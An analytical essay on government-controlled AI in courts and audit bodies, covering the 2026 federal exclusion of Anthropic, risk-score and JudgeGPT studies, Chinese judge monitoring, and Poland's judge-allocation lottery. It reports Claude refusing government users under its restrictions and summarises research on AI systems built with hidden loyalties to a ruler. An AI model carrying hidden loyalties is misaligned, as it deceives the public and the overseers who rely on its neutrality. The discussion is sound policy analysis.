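In February 2026 the government removed a vendor altogether after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. GSA took Claude off its purchasing schedule and its testing platform. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff it was disabling Claude but would preserve their user history. The department had given Claude to all of its staff only in December.

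A federal court in California suspended the president's order on 26 March, and GSA put Claude back on its schedule (GSA, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin of the same court ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon had also issued a designation under a different statute (Anthropic's appeals court brief, 2026), which the D.C. Circuit upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon could reasonably treat this as a security risk. An American department can therefore lawfully exclude a vendor because of how its model behaves, at least where it can point to national security.

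The exclusion extended beyond the executive branch, at least on paper. A 2025 agreement had offered Claude at a discount to all three branches, and GSA (2025) told judicial and legislative bodies to buy it on those terms through their own contracting channels. GSA ended the agreement on 27 February, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A court or the GAO, Congress's auditor, would have lost the discount but not necessarily access to the model, since an order to executive agencies does not bind either body and both could have tried to sign an ordinary contract.

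Inspectors general had less protection. The inspector general at Health and Human Services has staff inside a department that switched Claude off for its employees. Neither GSA's statement nor FedScoop's report mentions an inspector general, a court or the GAO, so it is unclear whether any of them lost access to Claude.

The low price made the dependence worse. Under the 2025 agreement each agency paid $1 for a year, which gave it little reason to plan for the end of the contract. The discount ran out on 31 October 2026. FedScoop reports that one agency planned to pay for six more months of services it called "vital", and that contracting experts questioned its justification. An audit office in the same position would have to find the full price in a budget that the executive may influence, or change tools in the middle of its audits. It would also have to save its material before the contract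 ended, because GSA's March draft required vendors to delete all government data at that point unless the government directed otherwise.

### Fewer people who might refuse

The broader worry behind these cases is that AI could replace people who might say no. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally need the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Some of these people refuse, delay or talk to the press. If AI systems can do their work, leaders need fewer people, and an old check on power weakens. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law, someone could build hidden loyalties into a system that looks neutral, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

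Capturing courts by older methods took many people. In Poland, many ordinary judges kept ruling against the government even after the justice minister had replaced court presidents. A ministry that runs one AI research assistant for all the courts would need only an administrator willing to edit its document store. Satterthwaite describes a partial example in China, where courts use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which rewards judges who conform to the model's output. Supervising so many judges by hand would take a large staff.

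Davidson and colleagues were writing about coups and AI systems far more capable than a legal search tool. Their argument is much weaker where a person still makes the decision. A judge who has read the file can rule against the ministry whatever her AI assistant returned, though how often judges do so is a separate question. The argument applies better to tasks that an institution has handed over entirely to AI. In the contract example, the auditors never saw the 40 contracts, so nobody had to persuade them to leave ministry A alone.

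A model can also refuse requests from government users, as Claude did under its restrictions. Those restrictions limited the government in some of the ways that reluctant officials used to, and the government responded by removing the vendor. The Pentagon has a good case, since a private company has no democratic mandate to decide which lawful orders a military can carry out. But the power to remove a vendor also lets a government choose a model that refuses less. GSA's decision in June to drop its ban on refusals suggests that vendors still have some bargaining power.

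One objection to the concentration argument is that software leaves better records than people do. A minister who phones a court president may leave no trace, but a system can log a change to a scoring rule with the date, the user name, and the old and new values. If the audit office could get that history, it would learn more about the 40 missing contracts than from questioning officials who do not remember the change.

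This holds only if someone turned logging on and kept the logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, which American agencies must preserve. A log becomes a record if, for example, the agency uses it in an investigation. A log that an employee keeps purely for convenience is probably a personal file, and some products let users turn logging off. The guidance is stricter about the system than about its use, since it lists purchasing documents, and code written by or for the agency, as likely records. It does not address whether a paragraph of standing instructions counts as code.

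Someone also has to want to examine the records. NOTUS learned how the new inspectors general were running their offices largely because employees talked to its reporters. If software had done those employees' work, it might have kept a more exact log of every deleted paragraph, but the inspectors general would have controlled that log. Better records therefore make up for the loss of potential witnesses only when someone outside the chain of command can read them.

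Private vendors are arguably a larger danger than government suppliers. Satterthwaite warns that few companies sell these systems, so a court may be unable to leave its supplier, and that trade secrets may keep judges from learning how the supplier trained the model. A state that stops paying the licence fee could lose access to its own data. A vendor can also change a model for thousands of customers in an afternoon, which no ministry can do. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon complained that a vendor had too much control.

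For courts and auditors, the government is a larger danger than the vendor, though the vendor is probably the larger danger for most other buyers. A software company has a stake in a small number of cases, such as disputes over copyright or its own contracts, while the state is a party to nearly every criminal trial and the executive is the subject of almost every audit. The vendor also offers little protection from the executive, since a company that wants government contracts has reason to please the people who award them. Gentile therefore wants private providers of court systems to be free from the influence of public authorities, but that would be hard for a company that has watched a competitor lose its federal customers over two contract terms.

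An oversight institution that contracts with the vendor itself can keep the ministry away from its settings, but the vendor will still be under pressure from the ministry. The institution's best protection is being able to switch models quickly. GSA's March draft would have helped by requiring vendors to let customers export their documents, histories and instructions in open formats that another system could read.

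## How far does an AI system shape what judges decide?

Control over an AI system gives a government influence over rulings only if the system changes what judges do. It can do so through suggestion, when a score, draft or summary alters how a judge sees a case, or through monitoring, when judges rule differently because software records their decisions and compares them with others. Researchers have measured the effects of suggestion in several courts with real defendants, but they know much less about the effects of monitoring.

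The tools with the longest record in court have had less effect on rulings than they would if judges were badly prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. This bias is the usual fear about such tools. If it were severe, whoever configured the software would have nearly as much power over rulings as the judges.

### Risk scores in American courts

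A risk score uses mostly a defendant's age and criminal record to predict how likely that person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Most risk scores are simple points systems, much older than language models. Kentucky has used one since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*.

In the early 2000s Virginia added a score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for a recommendation against prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go there, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of all such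 recommendations. They were lenient to young offenders, whom the score rated as risky, and they seemed to use the score less as the years passed. As many nonviolent offenders went to prison or jail as before the score was introduced.

Kentucky's experience gives more reason to worry about who sets the thresholds. Its judges already received a risk level for each defendant, and in June 2011 the state began to recommend that they not demand bail money from anyone at low or moderate risk, which meant a score of 13 points or less. The way the state calculated risk had not changed, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In cases near the cut-off, the recommendation alone raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

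Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Their scores gave judges no new information, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges were probably more lenient because whoever designed the recommendation would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. An official could therefore change many decisions by moving the cutoff from 13 points to 10, without changing the prediction.

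Two randomised trials measured more directly the effect of seeing a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Software calculated a bail recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate.

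The other trial took place in Utah, where judges set bail from a paper file without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report that these judges were much harsher than the software. They demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without seeing the recommendation, and in 46.1% after seeing it. Overall, agreement with the software rose from about 42% to 48% when judges saw its advice. Utah judges disagreed with the software far more often than Wisconsin judges did, but seeing its advice moved them by about the same amount, roughly six decisions in every hundred.

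Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Their evidence covers a few tools, mostly in the United States, and none of those tools writes text.

### Why control a tool that judges override?

These findings support a serious objection to much of the concern about government-supplied AI. If judges reject the AI's recommendations so freely, a ministry would gain little by tampering with them.

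The objection is right about any single case. If a doctored recommendation moves judges as much as an honest one, a minister who alters the score to keep a particular opponent in jail would change the outcome about six times in a hundred. In a prominent case, the judge will probably also read the file closely. Older methods, such as moving the case to another court, would work better.

The objection is weaker where a government cares about many routine cases at once. In a system that handles 10,000 bail decisions a year, six in a hundred is 600, and none of those 600 defendants could show that the recommendation had changed the decision in their case. A government that wanted harsher treatment of demonstrators, or fewer successful benefits appeals, might find a shift of that size worthwhile.

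The six-point figure is also an average over ordinary conditions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines American judges who face partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety. A judge's willingness to override a tool apparently depends on the consequences she would face for a mistake. Where a government influences judges' promotions or discipline, they would probably override its software less often.

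### What a summary leaves out

A judge who overrides a risk score has both the score and the case file in front of her, but a language model's summary can take the place of the file.

Suppose a ministry reclaims a woman's benefits because it says she failed to report a new job, and she appeals. Her file contains a letter in which she did report it. If the judge's AI assistant recommends dismissing the appeal, the judge can check that advice against the documents. If the assistant instead summarises the file and omits the letter, every sentence of the summary may be accurate, but the judge cannot correct the omission because she does not know the letter exists.

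Models vary in what they leave out of summaries. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law (2025)* had language models summarise Swiss court cases from a corpus of 200. The prompt gave them the role of judge, prosecutor or lawyer for one side, or no role. The role affected which facts and legal reasons the summaries included and which party they favoured. The standing instructions of a government-supplied system could contain similar wording.

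It is less certain whether such summaries change decisions. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both or neither. Highlighting cut the students' time by about 30% without any measured loss of quality, while summaries alone made no difference to time or quality. This is mildly reassuring, but the students also had the complaint itself, and the summaries were not written to mislead. There appear to be no trials that give sitting judges deliberately incomplete summaries and count changed rulings, so the case that omissions are dangerous rests on reasoning and on evidence about the models.

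A model can also push rulings in a direction that nobody chose. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. If judges adopted such a model's drafts, their rulings might become more consistent and less merciful. Many lawyers would welcome the consistency, but a model that follows precedent faithfully depends heavily on which precedents the operator supplies.

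If judges check everything the system writes, they lose most of the reason for using it. When a file takes an hour to read and its summary takes five minutes, the summary saves 55 minutes. Looking up five cited rulings takes perhaps ten minutes, so the judge still saves 45. But to find out whether the summary omits something, she has to read the whole file, which brings her total to 65 minutes. *From Process to Evidence (2026)* discusses this problem as the "verification-value paradox", in which a lawyer has to verify everything or accept the risk unless the tool itself has been tested.

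Courts already miss errors that are much easier to find. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reports that two American judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. It also reports that 38% of 112 federal judges surveyed had never used AI in their judicial work. Software can help with checking, but *Who Checks the Citations? (2026)* found that the best system it tested scored 68.8% on a measure that combines how many false citations a checker catches with how many of the citations it flags are actually false. Citations that misrepresent real rulings were the hardest to detect, and they are also the most likely to distort a judgment.

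The public may not notice when a judge stops checking an AI system's recommendations. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberal participants, the gap only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. The findings complicate the Canadian test of independence in *Valente*, which depends on how people would reasonably see a court, because their impression seems to depend more on whether a judge is present than on what she does.

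### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with a language model in working courts took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches 129,235 rulings and statutes by keyword and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, which cites them in footnotes to its answers. About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559 in all, enrolled. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 of them to receive the assistant and six training sessions on using it, 180 to receive the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 to receive only the general course.

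Judges who received the specific training submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had the assistant but only the general course. Districts where more judges had early access and training also resolved more cases. Courts in the median district, where about 20% of judges had both, resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. In blind comparisons of opinions that the same judge had written before and after the study began, another language model rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% of the time for the control group.

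The 6.3% rise in resolved cases is uncertain. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases, a large effect for an assistant they consulted about once for every five cases they decided. Court records cover whole districts, so the analysis compares districts by their share of treated judges, which depends on how many judges volunteered as well as on the lottery. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry also shows that the first control group was due to get the same access in September 2024, before the end of the year covered by the court figures. That would make the measured effect smaller, while differences between eager and reluctant districts could make it larger.

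The trial provides less evidence about whether the assistant changed who won. It found no increase in biased language about women or religion, but it did not have judges decide the same case with and without the assistant. It will be years before we know how many of the rulings appeal courts reverse.

The researchers also classified the judges' prompts. In nearly 60%, the judge wanted an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, the judge handed over part of the substance, asking the assistant to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. On these averages, such requests would affect at most about one case in 25. Training shifted use towards the safer tasks.

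In those cases the assistant's configuration matters most, and judges could not see or edit its standing instructions. The published instructions are harmless. They tell the model to help with research, drafting and translation, and to cite only the cases supplied to it.

The researchers know how judges used JudgeGPT because the platform kept login times, internet addresses and the full text of every chat. The judges had consented to take part in the study. A ministry that ran such a platform for a national judiciary would hold the same records.

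### Warnings about unusual judgments in China

Chinese courts have gone furthest in using software to supervise judges. They have published judgments online since 2014, which gave developers tens of millions of texts. Zhou Qiang, president of the Supreme People's Court until 2023, promoted "smart courts" partly to make rulings more consistent and improve oversight of judges.

One of the main tools is similar-case search, which compares the facts and charges in a pending case with earlier judgments and returns the closest matches. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court required judges to run such a search in several kinds of case, including those where a superior asks for one. Some courts added software that compares a draft judgment with the matches and warns if, for example, the sentence is well outside the usual range. The warning may go to the judge's superiors as well as the judge.

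A judge may ignore the warning, but she then has a decision to explain, unlike a judge who stays within the range. The effect can build up because later warnings depend on earlier rulings. Suppose a court hears the same ten theft cases every year. Its software warns any judge whose sentence is more than 1.25 standard deviations (a common measure of spread) from the average, and every judge who is warned moves the sentence six months towards the average.

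| Year | Sentences in months | Range without a warning | Judges warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 18, 18, 24, 24, 24, 24, 30, 30, 36 | 15.8 to 32.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 24, 24, 24, 24, 30, 30, 30 | 18.2 to 29.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 in all ten cases | 24 only | 0 |

Nobody in the example ordered a uniform sentence, yet judges who saw good reasons for a 12-month sentence moved toward the average. No real court would converge this fast, because real cases differ and many judges would stand by their drafts. Whoever chooses the pool of comparable cases can also move the average.

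*Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) is the standard account of the early years. It describes courts that led the world in automated monitoring of judges but had incomplete data and algorithms that nobody had properly tested. The researchers doubt that uniform rulings are necessarily fair, and suggest that part of the programme's appeal was political credit for technological progress. They warn that the software could reduce judges' authority, and that enthusiasm for algorithms and attacks on courts around the world could reinforce each other. They do not estimate how many rulings the software changed.

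Foreign critics sometimes understate the case for such systems. People in similar situations have a good claim to similar rulings, and a judge under pressure from a local official can point to the software as a reason to refuse. China's constitution promises independence to courts as institutions, not to individual judges, whose superiors have long reviewed their work, so the software extends an existing hierarchy. The same tool would be a larger break with tradition in a country whose law protects each judge from interference by colleagues and court presidents.

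In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court declared that AI may assist judges but not decide cases, and that users may decline its help. But since 2024 judges have had to search a national database of cases that the court reviews before adding them. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that official principles for judicial AI in China, the United States, Britain and Australia use the same terms, such as "transparency" and "fairness", with very different meanings. The right to decline AI help protects a judge less if the system still compares her ruling with other judges' rulings.

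### Comparing judges elsewhere

Other countries have the data for similar comparisons, which are becoming cheaper to make. The JudgeGPT researchers collected about 4,000 opinions and had a language model pick the better of two. Its choice matched the pooled view of two experienced Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, while the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The researchers compared groups of judges, but a court administration could use the same method to rank individual judges.

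One study of bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review found that some of the 62 judges it examined improve on the algorithm when they override it. The judges who did worse tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave. A ministry could use such findings to train judges better, or to press all of them to follow its software.

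Italy's justice ministry has been using European recovery money to build a data lake, a single store for data from the courts' civil and criminal case systems. Its purposes include statistical analysis, which Italy has good reason to want because its courts are very slow. The fear is that the data could also be used to identify judges who are slow or often rule against the state, though the ministry is not known to have done this.

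A 2019 French justice reform law made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to shop for a favourable court. American companies, by contrast, sell lawyers statistics on how individual judges rule.

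Stevenson and Doleac measured how each judge in Virginia responded to a risk score, and found that racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had most influence. The French rule hinders this kind of research, because researchers in France would risk prosecution if they compared named judges in this way.

The rule's wording also applies more clearly to companies and researchers who work from published rulings than to the state. A justice ministry that runs the courts' case systems already has each judge's name, rulings and working pace, and it is much less clear that the ban would stop it from comparing judges internally.

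## What happened when Poland's justice ministry ran the software that assigns judges?

Poland's justice ministry developed and operates the System of Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS, from its Polish initials), the software that has assigned judges to cases in the ordinary courts since January 2018. The ministry also writes the regulation that governs the system.

SLPS is a random number generator connected to a database of judges and cases. It does not learn from data, make predictions or read case files, so it is not artificial intelligence in any useful sense, although *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes it as powered by AI. It is still the closest precedent for AI that a government supplies to courts, because the executive provided software that affects who judges a case, and the judges who depended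 on it could not inspect it. SLPS poses a simpler problem than an AI research assistant, because most people can agree on what a fair lottery should do, whereas lawyers may disagree about what a fair summary of a file contains.

### Why leave the choice of judge to chance?

Suppose a court has seven judges, two of whom reliably favour the government. An official loyal to the government will assign every case it cares about to one of those two. Under a fair draw, each case has a two in seven chance of going to one of them. To be confident of the result under a fair draw, the government would have to win over most of the court, which is slow and conspicuous, as PiS found after 2015.

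Random allocation also protects judges from the leaders of their own court. A court president who cannot choose which judge hears a case cannot keep sensitive cases away from an independent-minded judge or overload her with tedious ones. The losing party also has less reason to suspect that someone picked the judge. This matters where the test of independence is how people can reasonably see the court, as it is in Canada.

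A lottery is only one way to achieve this. German courts mostly assign cases by a plan that a committee of each court's own judges sets before the year begins. The plan might use the first letter of the defendant's surname or the order in which cases arrive. A plan is easier to check than a draw, but also easier to exploit, because a litigant who can predict the next judge can delay filing to get a different one. In either system, nobody who knows what a case is about should have a say in who hears it.

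In 2017 Poland's parliament passed a law that required cases to be assigned to judges at random and let the justice minister replace court presidents at will. Until then the heads of division, the judges in charge of a court's sections, had considerable influence over who got which case. The law reduced their influence, but the new assignment system ran on the ministry's computers.

### How SLPS works

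For each case, SLPS needs a list of the judges who could hear it, their dates of absence and a workload coefficient for each. A judge with ordinary duties has a full coefficient, and one who also manages a division has a lower one. The program then draws a judge with the random number generator and produces a report of the draw, which is the court's evidence that the right judge is hearing the case.

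In the simplest version of such a draw, a division with five judges at full weight and one at half weight has a total weight of 5.5. Each full-weight judge has a 1 in 5.5 chance, or about 18%, of getting the next case, and the half-weight judge has about 9%.

The ministry wanted SLPS to distribute cases evenly as well as randomly, and these aims conflict. Suppose ten judges with equal weights share 200 cases a year. If the draws are independent, each judge gets 20 cases on average, but a given judge will get fewer than 12 or more than 28 in about one year in 20. To even this out, the program has to lower the chances of judges who already have many cases, which makes the next draw easier to predict. In the extreme case, if each judge must get exactly one case in every ten, anyone who knows the first nine results also knows the tenth. In Poland, the ministry set up the program and so decided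 how much randomness to give up.

### Four years to see the algorithm

In 2017, while SLPS was still in testing, the Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for the algorithm, and the ministry refused. In 2018 the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw upheld the refusal, ruling that the algorithm was not public information. As a result, for the first three years the system was in use, litigants and most judges had to trust that it was fair.

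The Supreme Administrative Court reversed this in 2021. As Mazur explains in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, the court considered the purpose of the information and disregarded its format. The steps for choosing a judge concern the citizens whose cases are at stake, just as much when a computer carries them out. The court also pointed out that the minister's regulation listed the principles SLPS should follow but didn't explain how the program worked. Nobody outside the ministry could therefore tell whether the program obeyed the regulation.

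The court victory covered only a step-by-step description of the algorithm and left open whether the source code is also public information. The ministry published 46 pages of text and diagrams but not the code. According to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), the engineer Jan Żankowski reviewed the pages and concluded that a programmer could write a working version from them, despite some undefined parameters.

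Żankowski still did not think the public could fully trust the system, and publishing the source code would not have changed his mind. The code running on the ministry's computer might differ subtly from the published version, the random numbers might not be quite random, or someone might repeat a draw until it produced the judge they wanted. In the court with seven judges, an official who secretly discards unwelcome results has an 81% chance of getting one of the two friendly judges within five tries, and the report of the last draw looks like any other.

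He also found a control labelled "Exclude from the draw". The document did not specify who operates it or under what rules. The control may exist for a good reason, since a judge who is ill or related to a party should not be in the draw, but whoever operates it can shorten the list of judges.

Polish media had described politically sensitive trials in which SLPS repeatedly assigned the same judge to the same defendant. These reports are weak evidence of manipulation on their own, because such repeats also happen by chance. If a division has ten judges with equal weights, the chance that a defendant's second and third cases both go to the judge who got the first is one in 100. Among 1,000 defendants with three cases each, about ten would get the same judge every time, and journalists are likely to hear about those ten. To tell coincidence from manipulation, someone would have to compare all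 the draws with what chance predicts. The Foundation filed a second lawsuit for a report on every draw so far, and that case was before the Supreme Administrative Court when the Foundation announced its win in the first.

### What the auditors found

Poland's Supreme Audit Office audited SLPS as a government software project. Mazur quotes its conclusion that, up to the end of the audit, missing components and functions had prevented the system from achieving its goal of "random and even allocation of cases" to judges and other court staff who decide cases.

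This finding concerns an unfinished product and does not show that anyone rigged a draw. But uneven allocation can still affect independence. An overloaded judge has less time for each file and more delays for a superior to criticise. If she cannot see how the program computes her share, she cannot tell whether the cause of her workload is chance, bad design or punishment. At the time of the audit, the ministry was still refusing to release the algorithm to the public, but the auditors had their own right of access and learned more about the program than the courts that used it every day.

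### The *Rowicz* case

The main legal challenge to SLPS came from two commercial appeals over late payments. They were pending before the Regional Court in Warsaw when the court's college, a management body made up of court presidents, released the judge assigned to them, and SLPS drew a replacement. In February 2025 the Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a panel formed in this way was an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The case is called *Rowicz*, a fictitious name the Court of Justice uses to protect the parties.

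The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025) sets out the Warsaw court's six complaints. The college had allegedly released the first judge without legal grounds. A member of the executive had developed the generator and written its rules. Neither the judges nor the parties could see the source code or check how vulnerable the program was to error and manipulation. The program divided work unevenly among judges, which delayed cases. The proceedings might therefore be invalid, and the judge could not challenge the college's decision in court.

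EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary on the case, takes the secrecy most seriously. Courts normally presume that officials acted properly unless someone shows otherwise, which a party cannot do without examining the program. The commentary also argues that a fair draw can hide an unfair removal a step earlier, because the final choice still looks random. It assesses both problems using the test from the Court's 2021 judgment on Waldemar Żurek's transfer to another division, which asks whether people could reasonably doubt a judge's independence and does not require proof of bias.

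On 19 March 2026 Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the Court, delivered his Opinion. He accepted random allocation by a number generator, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He objected to the decision people made before the draw. In his view, EU law does not allow a college to withdraw cases from a judge, even with her consent, under legislation that sets no criteria and requires no reasons. He also considered that the judge did not need her own right to sue, as long as a court hearing the case could review whether the allocation was lawful.

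The Court gave its judgment on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that the new panel counts as an independent and impartial tribunal, even though the judge had no remedy. It said she had requested her release, whereas the Warsaw court had called the release arbitrary. It also found that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

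Under the judgment, a justice ministry may, at least in principle, run the lottery that assigns judges, but the rules must be transparent. Polish lawyers could use that condition to challenge SLPS. The system arguably fails it if the public has only the 46 pages, since they don't explain who may exclude a judge from a draw. Transparent rules also describe only what the program is supposed to do, so a litigant needs some way to check what it did in a particular draw.

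### Choosing two judges out of three

While *Rowicz* was pending, Żurek became justice minister and changed how the courts form panels of three. SLPS had drawn all three judges. Since October 2025 it has drawn only the reporting judge, who prepares the case, and the head of division chooses the other two under a procedure that the court's president sets. Żurek did not need approval from parliament or Poland's president because the allocation rules are in a ministerial regulation.

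300polityka's *Żurek* (2025), a report by a Polish political news site, quotes Żurek's defence of the change. He said judges had nicknamed SLPS the "ziobrolotek", after the Totolotek lottery and Zbigniew Ziobro, who was justice minister under PiS, because IT specialists had said that "one person in the Ministry of Justice" could determine who got which case. He also said the old system had caused chaos. A panel is certainly quicker to convene when somebody can pick judges who are free on the same day.

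Critics saw an attack on random allocation. *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), a paper from the Budapest think tank Alapjogokért Központ, has a chapter whose title accuses the Polish government of abolishing the random allocation of cases and manipulating panels in criminal trials. The paper is a polemic from a think tank close to Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, and Orbán's own government had let an official move corruption cases from court to court. The objection is still strong, because two judges can outvote the third on a three-judge panel.

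In the court with seven judges, a fair draw of all three panel members would put both friendly judges on the same panel one time in seven. If the head of division may freely choose the two judges who join the reporting judge, the head can give the friendly judges a majority every time. When the draw picks one of them as reporting judge, the head adds the other, and when it picks anyone else, the head adds both. The justice minister appoints court presidents, who appoint heads of division, so the minister indirectly influences who makes this choice. A president can remove most of the danger by setting a strict procedure, such as taking the next two names on a fixed rota, and many presumably have, but the protection depends on each president doing so.

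The change also does little to address the minister's claim about an insider. If one person at the ministry could steer the draws, that person can presumably still steer the draw of the reporting judge, the most influential member of the panel. Moving the system out of the ministry or letting outsiders check its results would be a better remedy. Żurek's ministry also inherited whatever logs SLPS keeps, so it is better placed than anyone to publish evidence of interference. Until it does, his claim shows only that interference was possible.

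### A draw that anyone can check

Żankowski suggested how a court could run a lottery that needs no trust. Besides the algorithm, it would publish the list of judges with their coefficients and take its randomness from a public source such as the results of the national lottery. For one case and seven judges with equal weights, the draw could work like this:

1. In the morning, the court publishes the case number and a numbered list of the seven judges.
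2. It also publishes the rule. The court will take a four-digit number from that evening's lottery, divide it by 7 and use the remainder to pick the judge. A remainder of 0 means the first name on the list, 1 means the second, and so on up to 6 for the seventh.
3. In the evening the lottery produces 1234. Since 7 × 176 = 1232, the remainder is 2, and the third judge on the list gets the case.

The losing party can repeat the calculation on paper. Nobody can rerun the draw to get a better result, because the lottery produces one number that everybody sees. The source code no longer matters much, since anyone could see that a program was wrong if it named any judge but the third. The method has a tiny bias because 10,000 possible numbers do not divide evenly by 7, so the first four judges on the list each win with 1,429 of the numbers and the last three with 1,428.

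The court has to publish the list before the lottery, because otherwise an official could put the preferred judge in third place. It also has to fix the workload weights in advance, because changing one judge's weight can move the case to another judge. Suppose the seventh judge works half-time. The court can give her one line on the list and each of the other six judges two, which makes 13 lines. Dividing 1234 by 13 leaves a remainder of 12, so the thirteenth line wins, and if the half-time judge is listed last, the case goes to her.

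A busy court can use one evening's lottery number for many cases. It can combine that number with each file number using a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a number with no visible pattern. Everyone who enters the same text gets the same result.

Poland's national lottery belongs to the state, so a very suspicious litigant might worry that the draw was rigged. Rigging a televised lottery to choose a judge is very unlikely, but the court can also add a second number, such as one taken from closing prices on the stock exchange. The remainder is then fair as long as at least one of the two numbers is random and nobody can set either of them after seeing the other.

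The method has some drawbacks. The list shows the public which judges are absent, which may reveal an illness, although the court need not publish the reason. As in any lottery, litigants might also file the same claim several times and drop all but the one that reached a judge they liked, but courts can send repeated claims to the first judge drawn. These problems seem small beside the benefit that it hardly matters who owns the computer, since any litigant could detect cheating even if a ministry ran the draw for every court in the country.

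### Before and after the draw

A checkable lottery shows that the court chose fairly from the list, but not that the list had the right names or that the judge drawn kept the case. The table gives the chance that one of the two friendly judges ends up with a case in the seven-judge court, depending on what an official does.

| What the official does | Chance of a friendly judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 in 7 (29%) |
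| Excludes three of the other judges before the draw | 2 in 4 (50%) |
| Withdraws the case from an unwelcome judge once, and redraws among the other six | 11 in 21 (52%) |
| Withdraws it up to twice, with a redraw each time among those who have not had it | 5 in 7 (71%) |

Every draw in the table is fair. Something close to the withdrawals happened to a judge in Słupsk, in northern Poland, in October 2021. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, the college of her regional court took about 70 pending cases from her without her consent, and the cases went to other judges. The college gave no reasons and refused to let her read the decision. She believed it was punishing her for challenging the lawfulness of a colleague's appointment and for setting aside a judgment by a court that did not meet EU requirements.

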